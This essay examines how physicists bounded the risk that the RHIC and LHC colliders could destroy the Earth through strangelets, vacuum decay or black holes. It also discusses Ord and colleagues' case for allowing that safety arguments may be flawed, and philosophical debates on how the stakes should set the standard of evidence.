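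Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. On the RHIC report's most conservative assumptions the factor is only about 10, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹². This is a serious problem for the strangelet argument but hardly matters for vacuum decay, because natural collisions so heavily outnumber RHIC's. Our survival had seemed to show that vacuum decay happens no more than about once in 14 billion years. Correcting for observer selection changes that limit to about once in one billion years, which weakens the bound from Hut and Rees by a factor of only about 14.

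### Black holes at the LHC

CERN commissioned the review by Ellis and colleagues before starting the LHC, which was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts. Four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division. The five calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The cosmic rays that have struck all the stars in the visible universe are equivalent to about 10³¹ programmes.

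These totals are not conclusive, because the problem of speed arises again. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might shoot straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The review therefore relied on a much more detailed study, *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano also co-wrote the review. He and Giddings used theory and evidence from nature in turn, and at each stage asked what would happen if the previous argument for safety failed.

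Giddings and Mangano first argue that tiny black holes should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by emitting radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. Nobody has observed this radiation, and they admit that the original derivation uses assumptions that are apparently invalid, but several other derivations reach the same result. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation. If quarks can collide to make a black hole, the hole should be able to decay into similar particles.

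If black holes do not evaporate, most of them should still have an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. This charge would slow them as they passed through matter, so the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 trillion electronvolts, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have left billions of them inside both, with no visible effect. Other stars like the Sun have survived too, so observer selection does not undermine this evidence.

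The remaining danger is a black hole that is stable and has lost its charge. Losing charge depends on much the same physics as evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed one without the other, but they examined the possibility anyway. A neutral black hole would pass through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival does not show that such black holes are harmless. The outcome depends on how fast a trapped one would grow.

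In theories with hidden dimensions, gravity is much stronger than usual at short distances and returns to its ordinary strength beyond a certain crossover distance. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is larger, a black hole could endanger the Earth sooner. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, can stop even neutral black holes, and cosmic rays would have produced black holes in them. If the crossover distance were above about 1.5 nanometres, those black holes would have destroyed the stars well within their known ages of a billion years or more. The stars' survival therefore rules out every crossover distance large enough for a black hole to endanger the Earth before the Sun dies.

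Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Their calculations do not require knowing what is inside a black hole, since most of its growth depends on its pull at distances where physicists understand matter well. This makes their argument better than the one about strangelets, where interpreting the natural record required guesses about strangelets themselves.

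### Plaga's black hole

A critic could still look for a black hole that would harm the Earth but spare the stars. Rainer Plaga believed he had found one, which he described in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never do. Plaga used a theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes evaporate slowly and radiate more as they grow.

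In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. It then radiates about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a third of the power that the Earth receives from the Sun. This radiation holds back further matter, so the black hole stops growing. Plaga expected catastrophic heating and earthquakes. A similar black hole inside a white dwarf would give off less than a millionth of the Sun's light, too little to notice, so the survival of old white dwarfs would not show that the Earth is safe.

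Plaga's second objection was that Giddings and Mangano had left out black holes lighter than three times the mass at which quantum gravity takes over. They did so because no theory describes such black holes reliably. According to Johnson, Plaga thought this might be a good assumption for research but not for an analysis of disaster risk. Such light black holes might pass through white dwarfs without stopping.

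Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga within weeks. In *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes* (2008) they calculated that a black hole of the size he described would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than his figure. They thought he had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius where it does not hold. In a later version of his paper, Plaga replied that he had followed Casadio and Harms throughout, and that his critics were simply insisting on the standard theory.

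This shows that he used the formula he meant to use, but it does not make the result believable. The scenario needs radiation to be weaker than usual, but for a black hole of that size his formula makes it vastly stronger. Casadio, Harms and a colleague also argued in 2009 that their theory does not lead to catastrophic growth. Plaga replied, fairly, that they had kept one free quantity in the theory below 10,000 kilograms, although experiments allowed higher values.

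The reply does not mention Plaga's second objection. He noted that in some models the stars would not stop dangerous black holes if the holes interacted with matter ten times less than expected. The gap is real but narrow, since such a black hole would also have to be stable and neutral. Plaga suggested roughly doubling the LHC's energy at each step and checking the results before each increase, to rely less on the comparison with nature.

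### A larger collider

Each new collider requires a new comparison with cosmic rays. CERN has considered a 100-trillion-electronvolt proton collider as a successor to the LHC. A cosmic ray needs about 50 times more energy to match such a collider than to match the LHC, and rays that energetic are much rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the analysis for a collider of this energy, again supposing that black holes never evaporate. In the fastest cases, a trapped black hole would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

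Sokolov and Pshirkov ruled out charged black holes because the Sun would stop them. Neutral ones are harder to rule out. A white dwarf cannot stop all the black holes that the most energetic cosmic rays would make. A neutron star can stop practically all of them, but its magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore had to consider other ways nature might make black holes near such stars.

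They also found that Giddings and Mangano's method undercounts the black holes that the Earth would trap. It assigns every black hole the lowest possible mass, which misses between 30 and 50 per cent of them for the larger collider. This does not change the conclusion about the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano had simply assumed that the Earth would trap some.

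## The view that a safety argument may itself be wrong

The undercount that Sokolov and Pshirkov found was harmless, but it had remained in a detailed safety study for eight years. A more serious mistake could go unnoticed just as long, and a bound such as 2 × 10⁻⁸ makes no allowance for one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that such a bound should allow for this possibility. They wrote with the LHC in mind.

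### The formula

Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe. That is the chance if their argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the safety argument being sound. The experts have estimated P(X | A), the probability of X given A, but whoever decides whether to run the experiment needs P(X).

Either the argument is sound or it is not, so

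P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), and the same goes for "not A". Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In the paper's example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, disaster remains unlikely, again at 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

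The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times what the experts reported, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed. If better physics of the same kind lowered the experts' figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

An argument that the catastrophe is impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but does not change the rest of the formula. So even if Bethe was right that ignition was impossible according to the theory, a cautious general could still give it a small probability.

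Correcting for the chance that a safety argument is wrong matters only when the estimated risk is very small and the possible harm is very large. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10 per cent makes almost no difference, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

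### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter, and then does the sums. With T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations,

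P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is false in detail but adequate for predicting the paths of most asteroids. The formula treats the correctness of the arithmetic as independent of the rest, since people can make arithmetic mistakes whatever theory they hold.

Calculation errors are the easiest to illustrate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's used metric ones. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

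The Castle Bravo bomb test is an example of a model failure. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers at Los Alamos were some of the world's best weapons physicists, and they knew that the stakes were high. They understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the break-up of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

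The paper's main example of a theory failure is less secure. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat through rock that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues attribute this error to radioactivity, a heat source then unknown. This is a common explanation, but according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, ignorance of radioactivity "was not where his error lay". Kelvin assumed that heat could leave the Earth's interior only by conduction. In a rigid Earth, the outer layers cool fairly quickly, so the heat still flowing out today seemed to imply a young planet. If hot material circulates in the interior, it can keep carrying heat towards the surface for billions of years. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also calls the neglect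 of this circulation the primary error. Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation would have left his answer unchanged, according to a passage quoted in *My Scientific American article on Kelvin and Darwin* (2021).

Physicists of the time understood convection, so Kelvin's mistake looks like another model failure. The paper also lists phlogiston and caloric, discarded theories of burning and heat, which fit the category better. Kelvin and the bomb designers both left out an important process, and the worry about the ignition calculation was that it did too.

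### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues first estimate P(not A) from retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Based on a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers have not been retracted.

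That evidence looks weaker now. They cited a finding that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) put the share at around 24 per cent. In a sample of about 12,650 retractions, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 27 per cent of the notices cited errors or unreliable results. Most of the other reasons were misconduct, such as faked peer review and manipulated images.

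Withdrawals from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, may be a better guide, since most of its papers are in physics, mathematics and computer science. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 6,018 withdrawals up to September 2024 that appear to be for critical errors. The server then held roughly 2.5 million papers, so about 1 in 400 had been withdrawn for this reason. Peer review, which many of these papers had not yet been through, might have caught some of the errors, but the count also leaves out the mistakes that plenty of authors must have left up.

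Ord and colleagues base their estimate of how often analysts make arithmetic errors on hospital data. Errors occur in about 5 per cent of drug administrations in the median study, and 15 to 40 per cent of those concern the dose, so staff get 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong. Ord and colleagues reason that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but not by many orders of magnitude, and settle on 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. The comparison is loose, because a nurse works out a dose once, on a busy ward, while several physicists may spend months on a safety report that hostile readers then check line by line. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader similarly objected that the LHC papers had already survived far more scrutiny than the average paper.

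Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) gives some reason to doubt this. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared results for the same quantity. If scientists had judged their uncertainty well and errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty about 6 times in 10 million. Differences that large occurred 2.4 per cent of the time in particle physics, 3.3 per cent in nuclear physics and 2.0 per cent in medicine. Physicists measured more precisely than medical researchers, but their estimates of uncertainty were no more reliable. In 1996 a German national laboratory published a value for the strength of gravity that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the combined uncertainty, and it took eight years to trace the cause to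 a plausible but mistaken assumption about one instrument.

Mistakes of this size would not overturn most collider arguments, which have margins of many powers of ten. Errors of logic might, and theoretical particle physics now has a documented example. In 2006 four physicists published a condition for the stability of a popular extension of the standard theory of particles, where "stable" means that the energy cannot fall without limit. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated their argument into Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof, and found a case that meets the condition but is unstable. Their main theorem is therefore false. The 2006 paper had been a standard reference for twenty years. Tooby-Smith had picked it partly because an error seemed unlikely, and it was one of the first research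 papers in physics to be checked this way. This is only one paper, and the error affects borderline cases that probably matter little to later work.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 AI papers from three leading venues. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake that might be substantive in 24 to 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and agreed with 263. But the numbers depend heavily on the checker. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three other models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read, and a spot check found that some of these reports were wrong.

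Most of these mistakes would not overturn a paper's conclusion, so it is unclear whether P(not A) should include them. If any slip makes a safety argument unsound, P(not A) is probably far above 1 in 1,000, but disaster is hardly more likely when an argument contains a slip than when it doesn't. The RHIC report's figure for gravity was wrong by a factor of tens of billions, but that error did not make the Earth any less safe. If only a fatal flaw counts, P(not A) is much lower and P(X | not A) may be higher. Either definition works as long as both probabilities use the same one. The retraction figures fit the fatal-flaw definition reasonably well, but the figures for drug-dose errors do not.

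### The LHC

Ord and colleagues try the idea first on the supernova argument for RHIC, whose bound they give as 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The derivation takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent,

which is more than a million times the bound. They add that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored observer selection. Experts had indeed missed a flaw, but it made little difference to the bound on vacuum decay and did not touch the supernova argument, which relies on distant stars rather than on our own survival.

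For the LHC they work backwards from a limit. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose that society will accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths. Then

P(X) ≤ 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

P(X) can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from argument failure, so P(X | not A) × P(not A) must also stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that P(not A) is as low as 10⁻⁴. That would mean that only one in 10,000 independent arguments of similar apparent merit contains a serious error. It follows that

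P(X | not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.15 per cent.

They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. They found no plausible combination of numbers that met the limit without one, and counting future generations would make the limit stricter. They praised Giddings and Mangano's layered case, but concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word and that people from outside theoretical physics should help with the next one.

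The LHC has since run for years without incident, but this is almost no evidence of who was right. A one-in-a-million risk would have been several times the limit, and we should still expect an uneventful run at that level of risk. One of Schneier's readers regretted in advance that running the collider would not settle the question, and wished for a "philosophy-of-science collider".

### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

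The result depends on P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is. Several of Schneier's readers thought this defeated the argument. One complained that multiplying unknowable probabilities produces "utterly uninformative answers". Another imagined publishing a paper to show that he would not be impaled by a pink unicorn. He argued that even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of impalement is not 1 in 10,000, because a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger.

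The formula multiplies the chance that a safety argument is flawed by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, so a possible flaw is not in itself evidence of danger. For unicorns, the second probability is close to zero. But that probability has to come from outside the formula, so the formula alone gives no way to distinguish colliders from unicorns or dropped pencils.

A comment under *Advancing Certainty*, a 2010 forum post by a contributor called komponisto, suggests that a calculation that turns out to be wrong gives no information, so one should go back to what one believed before seeing it. P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is then roughly what a well-informed person would have estimated without the argument. This estimate is still a judgement, but people can give reasons for and against it. For example, the theories that allow colliders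 to make black holes also predict that the holes evaporate, so someone who rejects those theories altogether loses most of the reason to expect black holes. Someone who doubts only the evaporation still has that reason, and so has more to worry about.

It therefore matters which part of the argument fails. Ord and colleagues split P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, into theory, model and calculation, but leave P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, as a single number. Splitting the second probability too would be more work, but it would let physicists say which failures are dangerous.

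Their backwards calculation partly avoids the difficulty by turning an unknown quantity into a claim that someone has to defend. Anyone who accepts their limit and their figure for flaws, and thinks the LHC was worth running, must believe that the chance of disaster was less than about 1 in 670 even if the safety report was seriously flawed. Many physicists would presumably agree at once, but their reasons would amount to another safety argument, which could also be wrong, though perhaps not for the same reason.

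### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Another objection is that a flawed argument might have overstated the danger, in which case doubt should lower the estimate as often as it raises it. Replacing P(A) with 1 − P(not A) in the formula and rearranging gives

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Doubt about a safety argument raises the estimated risk of a disaster whenever the disaster is more likely if the argument is unsound, P(X | not A), than if it is sound, P(X | A). Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X | A) is extremely low, "practically any value" of P(X | not A) will be higher. If P(X | A) is one in a billion, for example, P(X | not A) could be lower only by falling between zero and that number.

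This is right for colliders but not for every tiny probability, as the discussion of komponisto's post showed. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning. Its owner may have misunderstood the rules, but this is no reason to think that the mistake favours that particular ticket. The probability was already low because there are so many tickets, and it doesn't depend on a clever argument. The bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on vacuum decay does depend on one. Hardly anyone would have named so small a number without the argument, so if the argument fails, the number should rise.

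Forum users disagreed about how much doubt is reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had said that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. In *Advancing Certainty*, komponisto objected that this brings to mind a tired person talking for months, when a probability should measure the strength of the evidence. komponisto added that doubt about a model needs reasons, like any other belief, and that science's past errors are not reason enough, since we can find out why Kelvin was wrong and avoid his mistake. Alexander (2010) was more cautious, arguing in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that anyone relying on an argument should have less confidence (the external level) than the probability the argument assigns (the internal level), because the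 argument may be mistaken.

komponisto is right that a standard discount for error, applied to every argument alike, ignores what we know about the particular one. But the failure rate of similar arguments is itself a reason for doubt. And Kelvin is an awkward example of learning from mistakes, since more than a century later Ord and colleagues, in a paper about error, were still repeating the wrong explanation of his.

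### Whether the argument defeats itself

*Probing the Improbable* is also an argument, and it may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues accept this and work out what would follow. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the report's figure is 10⁻⁹ and theirs is 10⁻⁶. Weighting the two gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

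which is still a hundred times the report's figure. Even severe doubt about their method moves the answer by only a factor of ten.

The arithmetic holds, so the objection fails as a refutation. However, the same arithmetic would protect almost any argument for a larger risk, because large estimates dominate averages of this kind. If a crank puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the average cannot fall below 1 in 100,000, however good the case on the other side. The calculation also assumes that if the method is right, then 10⁻⁶ is right too, although that figure includes a made-up value for P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues say their method could lead to incorrect conclusions only if there were "a flaw in decision theory itself". That is true of the formula, but the method can also lead to incorrect conclusions if people put the wrong numbers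 into it.

### Reducing the chance of a flaw

No argument can remove all doubt about itself, but Ord and colleagues think a second, independent argument can help because it may hold even if the first fails. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Shared assumptions reduce this benefit, as with the four strangelet conditions.

They also recommend checking a model's predictions of smaller, more common disasters against the record. This works for asteroids, since small ones hit the Earth fairly often, but not for strangelets, since nobody expects small strangelet disasters. They have more hope for replication, in which other people repeat the calculations independently. But Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they appear close together in time, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influence them. A replication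 is therefore worth more if the people doing it don't know what answer to expect.

Computers now do some of this checking. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Proof checkers such as Lean check the steps they are given more strictly, but they cannot check, even in principle, whether the mathematics describes the physical objects it is supposed to describe (*AxQM*, 2026). They can bring P(C) close to 1 but cannot raise P(T) or P(M | T). If calculation errors and modelling errors each contribute a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, perfect arithmetic only halves the total. It would not have helped Kelvin or the designers of Castle Bravo.

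To reduce bias, the paper borrows a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero. A "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that it is real. Each criticises the other, and they revise the models and estimates over several rounds. Ord and colleagues believe that such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, though they offer no data for this. Kent did the red team's job for RHIC without being asked, and the published report improved. In Kelvin's case, the scheme would have required the blue team to answer his former assistant John Perry, who argued that faster heat transfer inside the Earth could reconcile the physics with the geology. According to American Scientist, Perry failed to convince the scientific establishment.

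## The view that the stakes set the standard of evidence

Ord and colleagues tested the LHC's safety argument against a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they had to assume because it can't be derived from physics. The same argument would have needed to be a hundred times more reliable if they had chosen a limit of 10, but might have passed easily with a limit of a million. Some philosophers and physicists conclude that the amount of evidence needed to call an activity safe depends on how much harm a mistake would do, with greater harm requiring more evidence.

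### Drugs and belt buckles

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work, whether or not they notice. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call the risk of such an error inductive risk. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

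Statistical conventions are an example. After n trials without disaster, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the probability of disaster per trial at 3/n, using the usual 5 per cent level. At 1 per cent, the bound would be 4.6/n. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously asked the question in that form. Six years later Buck published the figure of three in a million. It is unclear who made up that figure, but it is the kind of answer Rudner's question called for.

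Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires an ethical judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might have a small chance of containing live virus, low enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too high for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, gives one of them the wrong advice. It would be better for the scientist to report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

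Jeffrey's rule for deciding is to choose the action with the higher expected value. Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit B if all is well and a loss L if it is not, and that doing nothing brings neither. If p is the probability that something is wrong, going ahead is the better choice when

(1 − p) × B > p × L,

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L).

His example is a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, he should skate as long as the chance of the ice breaking is below one half. If falling in were a thousand times worse than that, the chance would have to be below 1 in 1,001. The stakes still set the standard, but the skater applies it, and the scientist only has to supply the probability that the ice will break.

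Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so must still make the ethical judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He counted the objection among the most serious against his view, and conceded that the view faced difficulties that might be fatal, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable.

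### Slides of rat liver

Nearly half a century later, the philosopher Heather Douglas took Rudner's side in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000). She developed the regress argument further in a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, and said that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it in his closing paragraphs, but he left unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability that they do not accept.

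Douglas also argues that scientists make ethical judgements long before they have a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Whoever examines the slides has to decide how to classify the doubtful ones. Calling too many of them healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

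Scientists cannot always avoid the problem by reporting their uncertainty. Douglas gives the example of researchers who take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Scientists also cannot just hand over the raw data, because few officials could interpret it. Douglas thinks scientists can use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence, so preferring dioxin to be harmless is no reason to conclude that it is.

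The researchers could partly avoid the problem with the slides by publishing two counts, one that includes the doubtful slides as cancer and one that doesn't. Jaffe and colleagues did something similar when they gave bounds on RHIC's risk under several assumptions, from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to no bound at all. But they preferred the lowest figure, partly because they thought iron nuclei were a reasonable stand-in for gold. Few people outside nuclear physics could have checked that, and a mistake would have harmed everyone. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but agrees with his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. The reasons are practical and include the form in which these scientists must communicate their results.

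### From 120 deaths to 10⁻²²

In 2003 Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. Physicists had used the Moon and exploding stars to derive upper bounds on the risk from RHIC, and Kent asked whether those bounds would be reassuring by themselves. The catastrophe would kill everyone, which then meant about six billion people.

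His first step was to multiply. The main bound from Dar and colleagues was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years, and

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

This is the worst case that the bound leaves open, not a forecast.

Kent recognised that the multiplication might seem misleading, because 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and few people worry about that. He defended it with two principles. The first is risk aversion, which means that a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been sure to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would set the limit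 on certain deaths below about ten.

If even one certain death is not negligible, a risk is negligible only when expected deaths are well below one:

p × 6 × 10⁹ ≪ 1, or p ≪ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The second principle is easy to accept, because the death of everyone seems worse than the same number of separate deaths. The first is more open to dispute, because someone might hold that a project certain to kill 120 people wrongs them in a way that a minute risk shared equally by everyone does not.

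Kent next compared the bounds with an existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. It also set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These figures applied to the people most at risk, and Kent took a typical accident to kill about five. Killing everyone is about 1.2 billion times worse than killing five people, so the equivalent limit is

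10⁻⁶ / (1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent used the stricter of the board's figures. The 10⁻⁵ limit would have given 10⁻¹⁴, and none of the bounds he considered is low enough to meet that either. A more important assumption is that a rule for waste sites, where more concrete or a better location can often reduce the risk, also suits an experiment whose risk may not exist.

His last step was to count future lives. He supposed that humanity could survive for the billion years the Earth has left, with about 10¹⁰ people alive at any time and lives of about 100 years. The number of lives at stake is then

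10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷.

This is about 10⁷ times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Settling other planets would lower it further. Kent noted that the radiological board also wanted future people to have at least as much protection as people alive now. But the board was protecting people who will exist from waste that may harm them, whereas Kent was counting people who would never exist if humanity died out. He admitted that it is hard to say whom their absence would harm. He suggested asking whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone. Anyone who answers no can skip this step and keep the limit at 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

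The bounds on strangelets fall far short even of that limit, which comes to 10⁻¹⁴ over RHIC's ten years:

| Evidence for the bound | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Multiple of the radiation-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | 2,000 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | 2 million |
| Moon: gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 | 200 million |
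| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 1 billion |

The limits can sometimes be met. The bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ on vacuum decay meets even the strictest of them, if the argument behind it is sound.

### The withdrawn reassurance

By these standards, the first version of the RHIC safety report was badly wrong about what its numbers meant. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but that bound was compatible with 600,000 expected deaths. They also wrote that the bound from exploding stars was 10⁸ times lower than RHIC's safety required. Kent pointed out that a collider that would probably destroy the Earth within five years could have met that requirement.

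After Kent's criticism, they dropped these descriptions. They also declined to say how high a risk would be acceptable or to weigh the chance of a catastrophe against the harm it would do.

This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, in which scientists supply a probability and others decide what to do about it. But these physicists had only an upper bound on the probability, which a decision-maker can put into Jeffrey's formula only as a worst case. The physicists also continued to say that well-established laws firmly exclude a disaster. In Rudner's terms, they had still accepted a hypothesis, and so had judged the evidence strong enough for the stakes.

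It is also unclear whether anyone else took over the decision. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or draw attention to the changes. In April 2003, almost three years after the collider started, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

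Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel and had helped to derive the bound from exploding stars, rejected Kent's kind of reasoning. According to Kent, de Rújula told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If he meant that the result is not a prediction of deaths, he was right, but Kent did not treat it as one. De Rújula and his colleagues had offered the bound as proof of safety, so it was fair to ask what it would permit. If he meant that the number of people at risk is irrelevant, his view implies that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is no worse than the same chance of killing one person, which is very hard to believe. A more serious argument is that probabilities below some threshold can be ignored, but 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be a high threshold when everyone's life is at stake.

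### Benefits and paralysis

Kent answered several objections raised in discussion, including that he had counted costs and ignored benefits. He thought this only partly fair. People who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people already know that it would advance physics, so that comparison takes the benefits into account. The objection has more force against the figure of 10⁻¹⁵. The small chance that RHIC contributes to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵, though RHIC might also contribute to a harmful discovery.

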